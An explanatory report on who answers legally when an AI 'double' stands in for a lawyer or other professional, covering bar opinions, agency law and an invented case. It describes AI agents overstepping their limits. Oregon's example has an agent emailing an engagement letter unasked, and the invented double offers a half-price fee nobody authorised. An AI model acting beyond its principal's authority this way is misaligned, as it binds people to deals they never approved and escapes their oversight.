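# Who answers for an AI agent that stands in for a professional

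## What an AI double is and what it means to answer for one

An AI double is an AI agent that someone builds from one professional's work, such as articles, recorded talks and past advice, and uses to answer or act in that person's place. An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human input. Lawyers, consultants, coaches, professors and company executives have begun to use doubles, usually because they can't see everyone who wants their time. A double can make mistakes, and the law has not settled who must put them right. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz says legal responsibility for AI agents is unsettled in the United States and expects courts to approach it through existing doctrines.

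Jeremy Allaire, who runs Circle, a company that issues stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency), first used his AI double as a writing assistant. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and a body of internal communications. He liked its drafts, so he opened the agent to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before they bring something to him. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, sends people who want his advice to "Lennybot". It has about 100 conversations a day, more than he could easily read. Rachitsky has since become an adviser to Delphi, the start-up whose platform he used, so he has an interest in praising it.

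Greg Buzek, president of IHL Group, which advises on technology for shops and hotels, sells access to his AI double for US$30 a month. The launch announcement, TechIntelPro's *IHL Group Launches JustAskGreg.ai* (2025), compared that price with corporate subscriptions of more than $50,000 and described a store of nearly ten million words of research. It also promised that the double "never hallucinates", meaning that it never makes things up, but this is a sales claim that a buyer would be unwise to rely on. Futurism found that executives' AI clones can sound authoritative while getting the basics wrong, so somebody has to check them.

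Harvard Business School uses AI doubles of seven professors and senior lecturers in Foundry, its online programme for people starting companies. The eight-week course costs $699. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Harvard’s $699 startup bootcamp has professors who never sleep* that 760 founders had taken part by August. The seven volunteered, sat for interviews and recordings, and gave feedback on the results. Founders rehearse investor pitches in front of the video avatars and can bring the chat versions into a group conversation for advice on a business idea.

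Clients do not always accept the substitute. Lou Shipley, who lectures at the school and teaches more than 500 students a year, offered his double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him instead. Adam Dorrell, a software executive, trained one on about two million words of his own material, hoping it would handle questions from prospective customers. The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), a reprint of the same New York Times article, reports that it never caught on. None of these reports describes a client harmed by a double, so anyone asking who would pay has to reason from older law and analogy.

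### How a double is built

The first ingredient is a corpus, the material that shows what the person knows and how they talk. Most doubles use existing work, but some law firms prefer to create new material. Vorys, Sater, Seymour and Pease, an Ohio firm of 375 lawyers, has worked with Stanford Law School on AI "personas" of 19 of its partners. According to Mehta's *The Law Firm Turning Its Partners Into Chatbots*, the developers drew on hours-long interviews about how each partner reasons instead of the partners' old files.

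The owner of a double on Delphi next gives it instructions, listing the goals it should steer a conversation towards and marking which subjects are in or out of scope.

The corpus and the instructions usually sit on a vendor's platform, such as Delphi's. In slides for a 2025 Stanford course, Delphi said that the owner connects their data, the clone learns from it and then talks to the owner's audience by phone, video, text message or website, and the owner manages the results and can join a conversation at any time. The slides list "No Hallucinations" as a feature. The vendor also supplies the cloned voice and face, and the screens where the owner can monitor what the double tells people.

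An AI double runs on a general-purpose language model, which another company, the model developer, has trained on a vast range of text unrelated to the professional. Allaire built directly on one of these models, Anthropic's Claude, and needed no specialist vendor.

When a client asks a question, a typical platform searches the corpus for related passages and passes them to the model with the professional's instructions. The model then writes a reply in the professional's manner. If the corpus has nothing on the point, the model may answer from its general training in the same voice. A wrong answer can therefore come from an article the professional wrote in 2015 and never updated, a missing instruction, a search that fetched the wrong passage, or invention by the model. The client sees only the reply, and the professional may be unable to tell which of these happened without the vendor's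 records.

### Drafting, talking and acting

Doubles differ a good deal in how much they do before a human looks.

The most cautious use of an AI double is drafting. At Vorys, one litigator consulted several partners' personas to strengthen the legal theory in a brief to the US Supreme Court, and associates have run their drafts past a simulated partner before showing them to a real one. Vorys says the personas do not replace lawyers and insists on human review of every response, so a lawyer sees the software's output before it can harm anyone. The firm has continued the project, and its web page *Artificial Intelligence* lists a Stanford video about it in November 2026.

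A double that talks to clients removes that person. Lennybot and Buzek's double both work this way, as does the double of Alisa Cohn, an executive coach who used to send people who could not afford her fee to her podcast and book. Dara Ladjevardian, Delphi's chief executive, thinks a double is like a book, one more way for people to get at what somebody knows. The comparison holds only up to a point, because a reader has to work out how a book's general advice applies to their own trouble, whereas a double responds to the details of that trouble, which is much nearer to what people pay a professional for. Vendors want lawyers to use doubles this way too. Personal AI's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI for Lawyers* pitches a "digital twin" that a lawyer trains on case data, notes and emails, and that then gives clients status updates and answers their basic questions. The pitch doesn't show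 that many lawyers have adopted the idea, but it has some support within the profession. Law360's *Lawyer AI Personas Are Coming To Law Firms* quoted Leonard Nuara, founding partner of Flatiron Law Group, who listed interviewing a client among the tasks a persona could help with.

Other doubles act through accounts and software that the professional has connected to them. Delphi's version is fairly limited. Its help page *Actions* describes doubles that send reminders, email a list of next steps when a chat ends, and check in on people after a week of silence, under rules that the owner sets. A Delphi webinar notice advertised the feature as a way to make a double "not just think, but do".

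General-purpose personal agents already go further. Zapier, a company that links software products to one another, lets an AI model look up a contact in a customer database and then email that contact, or build an automation that runs repeatedly. Customers can choose "managed" mode, in which a person picks a fixed list of permitted actions, or "agentic" mode, in which the model finds and adds the actions it needs during the conversation. Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, logged in to users' Amazon accounts and completed purchases. Amazon sued, and the companies disagreed about whether Perplexity had Amazon's permission, but not about whether the software could do the shopping. Existing technology is therefore enough to build a double that emails a contract to a stranger.

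A double can also move between these uses without anyone rebuilding it. Allaire's went from drafting for him to advising his staff because he decided to give them access.

### The people in the chain

The professional is the person on whom the double is modelled. Often there is also an employer, who may be the one in charge of the product. Harvard Business School, for example, sells the Foundry course, and its seven faculty members contribute to a product that is not theirs. A double may also stay with the employer after the professional leaves. Sensay, another start-up, plans to help firms build AI versions of departing employees, which would carry on as a kind of consultant. In a one-person practice, the professional and the employer are the same person.

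The vendor and the model developer stand behind them. The client is anyone who comes to the double for the professional's help, including someone who has not yet hired the professional or paid anything. The outsider is someone who never asked for advice but is affected by the double's conduct, such as a supplier who receives an order from it. The client and the outsider will generally know the professional's name, but they may not know which company hosts the double or which one trained the model.

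This list leaves out the double because courts are unlikely to treat an AI agent as a legal person, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. It cannot pay damages or appear in court. Kian Katanforoosh, a Stanford lecturer who founded an AI training company, told Osmonbekov that today's AI also "cannot put its own reputation at stake". A human or a company therefore has to answer for the double.

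### Three meanings of "answering"

Answering for an AI double can mean being disciplined for what it does, being bound by a deal it makes, or paying for a loss it causes.

Discipline comes from professional responsibility rules, the conduct rules of a licensed profession. A regulator enforces them with penalties up to loss of the licence. A lawyer who spends a client's settlement money on office rent can lose the licence even after repaying all of it. These rules apply only to licence holders, so an astrologer, for example, can't be struck off. Human Progress, quoting the BBC, reported that one British vendor, Coachvox AI, had around 150 clients, including chief executives, a fitness coach and an astrologer.

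Agency law largely determines whether a deal binds someone. A *legal agent* is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, under their control and with power to affect their legal position. That other person is the *principal*. When a gallery owner hires an assistant to sell prints, the owner is the principal and the assistant is the legal agent. The term is easily confused with "AI agent", which engineers use without implying anything about whether the software is or could be a legal agent.

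*Actual authority* is power that the principal has given the agent, in words or by implication. If the gallery owner tells the assistant to sell a print for at least $500, the assistant has express authority to sell it on those terms and implied authority to take a card payment and wrap the print. *Apparent authority* arises when the principal leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has the power to act. If the owner privately forbids discounts above 10 per cent but introduces the assistant to buyers as the sales manager, a buyer who doesn't know about the limit and agrees on 20 per cent off can hold the owner to that price. A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which is called *ratification*. An owner who learns of an unauthorised sale and knowingly keeps the money has ratified it.

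Paying for a loss has several possible grounds, and they differ chiefly in whether the person who pays must have done anything wrong.

- *Negligence* is failure to take reasonable care where a duty of care is owed, causing loss that the law will compensate. A surveyor never looks in the roof, and the buyer who relied on the survey later finds it full of rot.
- *Vicarious liability* is liability for another person's wrong, without fault of one's own, because of one's relationship with that person. A delivery firm pays when its driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist on the morning round, however well the firm chose and trained the driver.
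- A *non-delegable duty* is one whose holder remains liable for its performance even after handing the work to someone else. A school that hires an outside company to teach swimming may still have to compensate a pupil whom the company's instructor neglected.
- *Strict liability* does not depend on proof of fault at all. The keeper of a tiger pays for the mauling even if the fence was excellent.

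Sometimes none of these fits. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. For example, ten clerks might each handle one step of a benefits claim sensibly, given the information they have, and the claimant's payments might still stop. People disagree about whether AI doubles produce true gaps or only cases in which the responsible person is hard to find.

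The three consequences can occur separately. A regulator can discipline a lawyer whose client lost nothing. A principal can be bound by a bad bargain even if nobody was careless. The delivery firm above owes the cyclist money even though it broke no rule of conduct.

### An invented case

The following invented case includes one piece of bad advice and one unwanted deal, because different legal rules apply to each.

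An employment lawyer who practises alone builds a double to handle enquiries that arrive at night. The lawyer uses a vendor's platform, which runs on another company's general-purpose model. The double's corpus is the lawyer's own articles, talks and old advice notes. The lawyer also connects an email account and uploads a standard engagement letter, the contract by which a client hires a lawyer, so that the double can send it to people who want to go ahead. The lawyer gives the double no instructions about discounts.

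Similar products are already on the market. EconoTimes' *Vispo Launches AI Assistant to Handle After-Hours Law Firm Inquiries* (2026) reported the November launch of an assistant that answers visitors to law firms' websites and can direct them to a scheduling link. The assistant works from the firm's website text, so it is not a double of any particular lawyer, and it does less than the invented double.

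A worker who has just lost a job asks the double how long they have to file a claim against their former employer. The double says one year, but the deadline is 180 days. The worker tries to file in the eighth month and learns that they have lost a claim worth $80,000.

That same week, the double emails another visitor an engagement letter at half the lawyer's usual fee. The visitor signs and returns it. Neither visitor has dealt with the lawyer before, and the lawyer doesn't read either exchange as it happens.

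## The view that the licensed professional answers for everything

The bodies that license and guide lawyers say that when an AI agent stands in for a lawyer, the lawyer answers for it. Several US state bars have now put this in writing, and they mostly present it as an existing duty applied to a new tool.

Supporters of this view argue from how licensing works. A state examines a person's knowledge and character, then lets that person do work it forbids to nearly everyone else. Nobody has examined the AI agent in this way, so if a lawyer could hand it the work and step back, clients would be getting unlicensed help under a licensed name. Supporters conclude that a lawyer may take help with the work but must supply the judgment, and must supervise a helper more closely when it can act alone.

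The usual starting point is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. The ABA doesn't license anyone, but nearly every state has based its conduct rules on the ABA's model. According to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), the ABA's position is that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work for a client, whether or not AI was involved. They need a reasonable understanding of what a tool does and how it fails, but they don't have to become engineers. A lawyer who submits AI-written work without checking it can breach Rule 1.1, which requires competence, and Rule 3.3, which requires honesty towards courts. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) also puts ultimate responsibility on the lawyer, "not the tool". Opinions like these are advice on how the rules apply, and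 a disciplinary tribunal can disagree with them.

Opinion 512 fits drafting better than it fits software that talks to strangers at night, which Oregon's bar has tackled most directly.

### Oregon and the letter nobody asked for

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208) concludes that lawyers may use chatbots for marketing and for taking on clients, with qualifications. The bar's governors approved the opinion in February 2026.

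The opinion gives an example similar to this report's invented case. A lawyer gives an AI system the goal of engaging a person as a client. The system splits the job among several agents. One gathers the person's information, another drafts an engagement letter, and a third enters the details in the lawyer's records. One of them may decide that sending the letter would advance the goal, and send it without telling the lawyer. The recipient might then reasonably conclude that they have a lawyer, even if the lawyer never meant to represent them.

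That conclusion matters because in Oregon a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, even if the lawyer didn't intend to form one. Once the relationship exists, the lawyer owes the client competence, diligence and communication, and a deadline could already be running before the lawyer learns of the new client.

Some duties apply even if no lawyer-client relationship forms. Under Rule 1.18, a lawyer must protect what a prospective client has told them, and a lawyer who learns enough can be barred from acting for the other side. Suppose a dismissed worker describes a dispute in detail to a lawyer's AI double, and the employer calls the same lawyer the next morning. The lawyer may have to turn the employer away, even if the lawyer hasn't read the worker's conversation with the double.

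The Oregon State Bar recommends clear disclaimers on both the website and the chatbot. It also suggests that the system automatically notify a responsible lawyer, who can promptly review the exchange and decide whether a lawyer-client relationship has formed. The lawyer can then take the case forward or tell the person that they have no lawyer. Trained staff may do this review.

A disclaimer helps, but "This is not legal advice" is less convincing when the next message answers the client's own question in the lawyer's voice. The bar also worries about clients in distress, and Rule 7.3(a) forbids lawyers to solicit people whose physical, emotional or mental state prevents a reasonable decision about hiring a lawyer. A chatbot might carry on talking to someone sacked that afternoon, when a human might notice that the person is in no condition to sign anything.

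The Oregon bar considers it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval when agents can send emails or letters by themselves, but does not order it. It is firmer about legal advice. Lawyers must be careful that a chatbot does not attempt to give any, because they could be implicated in the unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal work by someone without a licence. The bar's qualified approval therefore suits an automated receptionist much better than an agent that stands in for a lawyer.

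### Who or what the lawyer supervises

Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyers they supervise act consistently with the lawyers' own duties. It was written for people such as paralegals and outside contractors, so each bar has had to decide how the rule applies to AI agents.

NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* points out that under the rule the lawyer is supervising the vendor, and that the AI agent is not itself an "assistant". The lawyer might check the vendor's references, security policies and hiring practices. The Oregon State Bar also wants lawyers to look into any third-party software the product is built on, which would include the general-purpose model.

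The Alabama State Bar treats the AI as the nonlawyer assistant. It wants a documented human checkpoint before an agent takes any action on a client matter, a written list of what the agent may do alone, and regular audits of its activity logs. It also reprints ten "commandments" for legal AI agents proposed by the lawyer Steven Cordero. The first is that an agent should accept prompts only from the attorney. A double that serves clients breaks that rule whenever a visitor types a question.

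In a footnote to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bar's ethics committee writes that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover the people in the firm who use the technology. Washington's bar also applies those two rules mainly to people. Its example is a senior partner who introduces a research tool with a brief email and then barely reads a motion that a colleague wrote with it.

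The differences matter most when something goes wrong despite a careful choice of vendor. Under Oregon's reading of Rule 5.3, the lawyer can point to the checks they made, but must still show that they understood and monitored the tool. Those checks are hard to make for someone who builds directly on a large company's model, as Jeremy Allaire did. A sole practitioner, for example, can't realistically inspect that company's hiring. Alabama's comparison with an assistant is easier to apply because lawyers already know how to review a junior's work, but a paralegal can notice that a question is beyond them and ask the lawyer, which an AI agent may not do. California's approach avoids both problems because the lawyer's duty doesn't depend on there being a person to supervise.

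California's version has its own weakness, because the state's Rule 1.1 forbids only incompetence that is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A lawyer who, through ordinary carelessness, fails once to check a double may not have broken the rule.

### California moves from advice to law

Under the State Bar of California's guidance, a lawyer must not let an agentic system make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise act as a representative "without meaningful lawyer supervision" and review. The lawyer's duty to oversee a system grows with the system's autonomy. An agent must not send client information outside the firm on its own without safeguards and human review.

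The guidance doesn't define "meaningful", but elsewhere it makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings. Read literally, that rules out a double that answers a client while the lawyer is asleep. Critics object that anyone who reviews everything loses the benefit of an autonomous agent (discussed in a later section).

California has been slower to change its conduct rules. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court told the bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the official comments on the rules, and also to consider agentic tools. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, explained that the resulting proposals would change only the comments, and that the Supreme Court would have to adopt any rule changes.

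The State Bar of California closed two rounds of public comment on proposed AI amendments in May and August 2026, and its *Public Comment* lists proposed amendments on AI as now open for comment until 12 January 2027. The second-round version, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would have lawyers exercise professional judgment over what goes into an AI tool as well as what comes out. Its change to Rule 5.3 concerns teaching human assistants to use AI properly and doesn't make the AI itself an assistant.

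California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), includes the sentence "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The prohibition has no exception for a single careless lapse. Lawyers must also take reasonable steps to verify what an AI produces and to correct errors in any material they use.

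The word "delegate" is hard to interpret, and Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) asked what it meant before the bill passed. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reported the law firm Holland & Knight's view that AI may still help with research, drafting, correspondence and similar work, as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment and analysis. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

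An article states a rule for everyone, and somebody still has to decide how it applies to the person asking. When a double decides this without a lawyer, it is difficult to call its work assistance, even though its owner might argue that they delegated no judgment because the answers come from their own articles and old advice.

Florida's bar may go further. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that under a draft opinion, lawyers should never let AI agents negotiate claims, take depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial) or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The draft also calls for clients to be told when they are communicating with an AI program. An ethics committee was due to vote the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring.

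### Haupt's case for regulating the human

The legal scholar Claudia Haupt defends this view more generally in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (2019). She begins with why professions have special rules. Clients need knowledge they don't have, and they usually can't judge whether the advice they get is good. The law deals with this by licensing advisers, requiring loyalty and care from them, and holding them liable for bad advice.

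A worker who can't tell whether a lawyer has the deadline right will have the same problem with an AI double. Haupt therefore argues that regulators should start with the existing relationship between professional and client and keep the obligations on the human who uses the AI. A separate code of conduct for the software wouldn't cover the person who decided to use it.

This is a good argument against letting professionals use technology to escape responsibility. Holding the professional responsible is also practical, because they already have a regulator, a complaints process and something to lose.

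Haupt concedes, however, that the threat of discipline can improve a person's behaviour but not an AI's, and that disciplining the programmers instead works less well the more independently the system learns and operates. One reply is that discipline only has to influence the professional, who can switch the double off. This works if the professional can see that something is wrong.

Haupt's second and more damaging concession is that licensing the AI is a secondary matter only while it complements a human adviser and works under supervision. Once the AI gives advice unsupervised, Haupt considers the question urgent and thinks the system itself should need a licence in advance. The argument is therefore strongest for the partner personas at Vorys, where a lawyer reviews every response, and weakest for the doubles that come closest to replacing the professional.

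### Doctors, therapists, brokers and English litigators

Medical regulators have taken much the same position as the bars. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted guidance in April 2024 saying that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The guidance assumes that a doctor stands between the software and the patient, so it is less useful when a patient consults a doctor's double directly.

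In 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids licensed therapists to let AI, even supervised from a distance, communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The state can also fine companies up to $10,000 per violation, so the law also applies to people without a licence. A therapist's AI double could not legally talk to clients about their depression there, however well it did so.

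Finance places more responsibility on the firm. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI, whether they build the tool or buy it. One of those rules requires each firm to have a system for supervising its staff's work. An individual broker can still face discipline, but the firm can't treat the broker's AI stand-in as the broker's private project. This makes sense when the employer controls the product and earns most of the money from it.

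English courts have considered the related question of how much a lawyer may delegate to other people. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the High Court held in 2025 that an employee without the necessary authorisation could not conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. The ruling alarmed firms that relied on such staff. The Court of Appeal reversed it in 2026, holding that an unauthorised person may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised lawyer if the lawyer supervises properly and remains responsible for the tasks.

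*Mazur* distinguishes handing over a task from handing over responsibility for it. American bars are trying to draw the same distinction for AI, and SB 574 would be easier to follow if it did too. *Mazur* was about human employees, though, so it doesn't establish that a solicitor can delegate to software.

### What lawyers have been punished for

Regulators have already disciplined lawyers for unchecked AI work. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer used an AI tool to write a motion and filed it without checking the citations, some of which were fictitious. The lawyer discovered the problem but didn't tell the court. According to the Washington State Bar Association, the discipline rested on the duties of competence, diligence and candour. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, with all but 90 days conditionally set aside.

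California is now bringing similar cases. Mohebbi and Brewer mention three disciplinary matters that the State Bar publicised in April 2026, all involving AI misuse and made-up authorities in court filings. In another case, a lawyer faced a still unproven accusation of using nonexistent citations, and a State Bar judge declined to send the lawyer to an alternative discipline programme. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that the lawyer had offered no grounds for a referral and that the judge doubted there could be any.

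These cases show that "the AI did it" is a poor defence. But they all concern documents that a lawyer filed in court, where a judge and an opponent had reason to look up the citations. Nobody is checking what a double tells a client in a private chat. The client may never discover a mistake, or may discover it long afterwards and blame themselves for missing a deadline. Regulators who rely on complaints will hear about only some of these errors.

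### Where the licence stops

The rules don't make a lawyer responsible for everything. The ABA's model Rule 5.3 requires *reasonable* efforts and makes a lawyer responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct in particular circumstances, such as when the lawyer ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. This is far from strict liability, so a lawyer who tests a double thoroughly, limits what it can do and reads its conversations every morning might break no rule even if the double harms someone.

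Bar officials often use "responsible" in a broader sense. The Alabama State Bar, for example, makes lawyers responsible for *all* legal advice that AI-assisted systems generate. This is reasonable if it means the lawyer must take charge of the problem and try to fix it. It doesn't follow that the lawyer deserves punishment for every error, and regulators would probably find it hard to discipline someone who had taken every precaution they recommended.

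Discipline also does little to compensate the client. A tribunal can sometimes order a lawyer to repay a client, but it mainly exists to protect the public from unfit lawyers. The introduction to the ABA's model rules says that breaking a rule should not by itself entitle anyone to sue, though it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard. A client who has lost a claim would ordinarily have to sue for malpractice to be compensated, and might then depend on the lawyer's insurance, which a later section discusses.

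The largest gap in this view is that many people with doubles have no licence. Greg Buzek advises shops on technology and Alisa Cohn coaches executives, and neither needs a licence to do so. Harvard could stop using a professor's double, but it would be acting as an employer, without a licensing board's powers.

The professional responsibility view covers unlicensed owners only when their doubles happen to do work that requires a licence. For example, an executive who has just been pushed out might ask a coach's double whether to sign a severance agreement. If the double gives legal advice, the state may have a case against the coach for practising law without a licence. For ordinary bad coaching, the client has to rely on contract, negligence or consumer law.

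### The missed deadline and the half-price letter

The employment lawyer in the invented case has a licence, and would have trouble defending the advice about the deadline. The Alabama State Bar gives the example of a law firm's chatbot that answers prospective clients' legal questions. If the chatbot gives specific advice without a warning that it isn't an attorney, and without an attorney's review, it may be practising law without authorisation, and the lawyer who deployed it may be responsible. The bar also warns lawyers not to let AI give clients legal advice unsupervised, so I think a warning label alone would not be enough. California's guidance condemns the same conduct, and from January a lawyer there who did this would also face the ban on delegation.

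None of this requires the worker to have become a client. If they had, the lawyer would also owe them competent advice under Rule 1.1. Whether they became a client depends on what they reasonably believed. One question and one reply may not be enough, especially beside a clear disclaimer, but the argument that they were a client would be stronger if the double had promised to track the deadline.

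The lawyer's worst failure was leaving the conversation unread. The worker had just lost the job, so almost all of the 180 days remained. If the lawyer had read the exchange the next morning, as Oregon's bar recommends, a short email would have saved an $80,000 claim. A regulator might forgive the double's mistake at midnight more readily than the six months in which nobody checked it. But disciplining the lawyer would not get the worker the $80,000.

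The lawyer needed to approve the engagement letter before it went out, because the visitor might sign it before the lawyer read the exchange the next morning. The lawyer is more to blame than the one in Oregon's illustration, whose agent sent a letter unasked, because this lawyer had chosen to let the double send letters. They also said nothing about discounts.

A signed copy of the lawyer's standard letter is strong evidence that the visitor reasonably believed they had hired a lawyer. The lawyer would then owe the visitor competent work, whatever the fee, and might already have a conflict of interest if the visitor's opponent was an existing client. But the conduct rules don't settle whether the visitor can insist on paying half. NWSidebar notes that Oregon's opinion doesn't address the contractual effect of an AI quoting a fee. That effect depends on whether the double's offer counts as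 the lawyer's own.

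## The view that agency law makes the agent's acts the professional's own

Agency law sets out when one person's acts bind another. People who apply it to an AI double would treat the double much like an assistant the professional has sent to do business. If the double offers half price, the professional must honour the offer as their own.

The best argument for this view is that it protects people who deal with agents. If a principal could keep the profitable contracts that an assistant made and disown the others, sensible people would stop dealing with the assistant. Trade through agents would then almost vanish, as Riedl and Desai argue in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), and businesses could grow no larger than their owners could manage in person. The argument applies easily to a double. Someone using a lawyer's double at midnight can't ask the lawyer whether the price is right, whereas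 the lawyer chose the software, wrote its instructions and will collect the fee.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a business owner who lets software handle sales and finds that it has sold a product for half its value. They also mention a real chief executive whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, and who honoured them. But they do not think that software is a legal agent. They would borrow from agency law "only by analogy", as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and they want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they work for. They also warn that treating software as a person could shield companies from liability. Anyone who wants agency law to bind the professional can use their reasons for protecting third parties, but must find the legal basis elsewhere.

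### What makes someone a legal agent

Judges built most of American agency law case by case. Lawyers usually look it up in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it. Under its definition of agency, the principal must show assent to the arrangement, the agent must agree to it and act on the principal's behalf, and the principal must have the right to control the agent.

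The invented employment lawyer showed assent by connecting an email account and uploading an engagement letter for the double to send. The double also acts on the lawyer's behalf, since any client it signs up is the lawyer's client. Control is less straightforward, because a person can pay for something without controlling it. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), which DeMott discusses in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, a company had paid $8,000 to sponsor a website but was not the operator's principal, because the sponsorship deal gave it no say over what the operator published. A lawyer who writes a double's instructions and can switch it off has much more control than the sponsor had.

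The agent's agreement is the hardest requirement to meet. A human assistant can refuse the job or resign, but a double can't agree to anything, so on a strict reading the agency relationship never begins. The doctrine is still worth working through as if the double were human, because courts may want to reach the same results on other legal grounds.

### What the agent has power to do

An agent has actual authority to do something if, when doing it, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive carrier, because the job was urgent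 and the boss gave no other instructions.

The lawyer's silence about discounts probably did not give the agent authority to offer one. A new receptionist whose job was to send out the standard letter would hardly conclude that she could offer half price.

The visitor can still rely on apparent authority if they reasonably believed that the agent had authority to act for the lawyer, and the lawyer's own conduct led to that belief. DeMott compares two cases that show how much conduct is needed.

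In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with a Recovery Express email address agreed to buy scrap railcars from a railway company. He took the railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address but did not employ him. The court ruled against the railway, reasoning that if a company email address were enough to show authority, even the night watchman could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

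*Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917) reached the opposite result. Edison's company hired singers to perform live so that audiences could compare them with its recordings. It had told its booking agent to make the singers' pay depend on each recital's revenue, but the agent promised them unconditional fees, which were normal in the music business. The company had to pay those fees because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit on the agent's authority.

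A principal who made no representation can still be liable for carelessly letting someone believe that an agent had authority, if that person reasonably relied on the belief and suffered a loss as a result. For example, the visitor might have turned down another lawyer.

Ratification can also make up for missing authority, but the principal has to know the important facts and accept the whole deal. For example, a lawyer who reads the signed letter and starts work on the case can't then reject the price.

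If a human agent exceeds their authority, the other party can sue the agent, because agents implicitly promise that they have the authority they claim. Nobody can sue an AI double, which strengthens the case for holding the lawyer to the deal the double made.

### Wrongs and frolics

The missed deadline involves a different doctrine, *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), the most familiar form of vicarious liability. It makes an employer liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The American Law Institute counts an agent as an employee for this purpose if the principal has the right to control how the agent does the work, even if the work is unpaid.

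An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. An employee who goes off on an independent course, with no intention of serving the employer, acts outside that scope. Lawyers call this a "frolic", after *Joel v. Morison*, an 1834 English case about a servant with a horse and cart. The delivery firm in the earlier example would probably not have to pay if its driver had borrowed the van to visit a friend 50 miles away. Courts can interpret these limits in favor of victims. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), the government had to pay for damage that a drunken sailor did to a drydock on the way back to his ship.

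If the double were a human receptionist, the worker who lost the $80,000 claim would have a good case, because answering questions would be part of the receptionist's job and guessing at a legal deadline would be careless. But an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong the employee committed, and software can't be careless the way the people who build and use it can. A panel of English legal experts has concluded that nobody is vicariously liable for software (see the next section). The worker would be wiser to argue that the lawyer was careless.

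### Software as a tool that binds its user

The Restatement deals with software in a comment, which Wu quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program can't hold rights or owe obligations, so it can't be a principal or a legal agent. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a program with a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

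This means the view isn't literally true, but it may also leave the professional with fewer excuses. An employer can sometimes argue that an employee was on a frolic, acting for their own purposes rather than the employer's, but according to DeMott the user of a malfunctioning program can't make that argument, even if neither the user nor the designer expected the malfunction.

American legislation takes the same approach. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. The official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its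 own, despite the name. The introductory note adds that the tool's actions bind its user even if no human reviewed the transaction.

Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), the state's version of the uniform act, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person, for instance when that person freely does something they have reason to know will complete the deal. Ordering a book from a website works this way, and the same rule can cover a visitor who signs a letter emailed by a professional's AI double.

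The Act rules out the objection that no human was involved, but other law still decides whether a message counts as a particular person's, and mostly decides what happens when somebody makes a mistake. The drafters assumed that an electronic agent would stay within its preset programming. They also foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and thought courts could read the definition of an electronic agent to take account of it.

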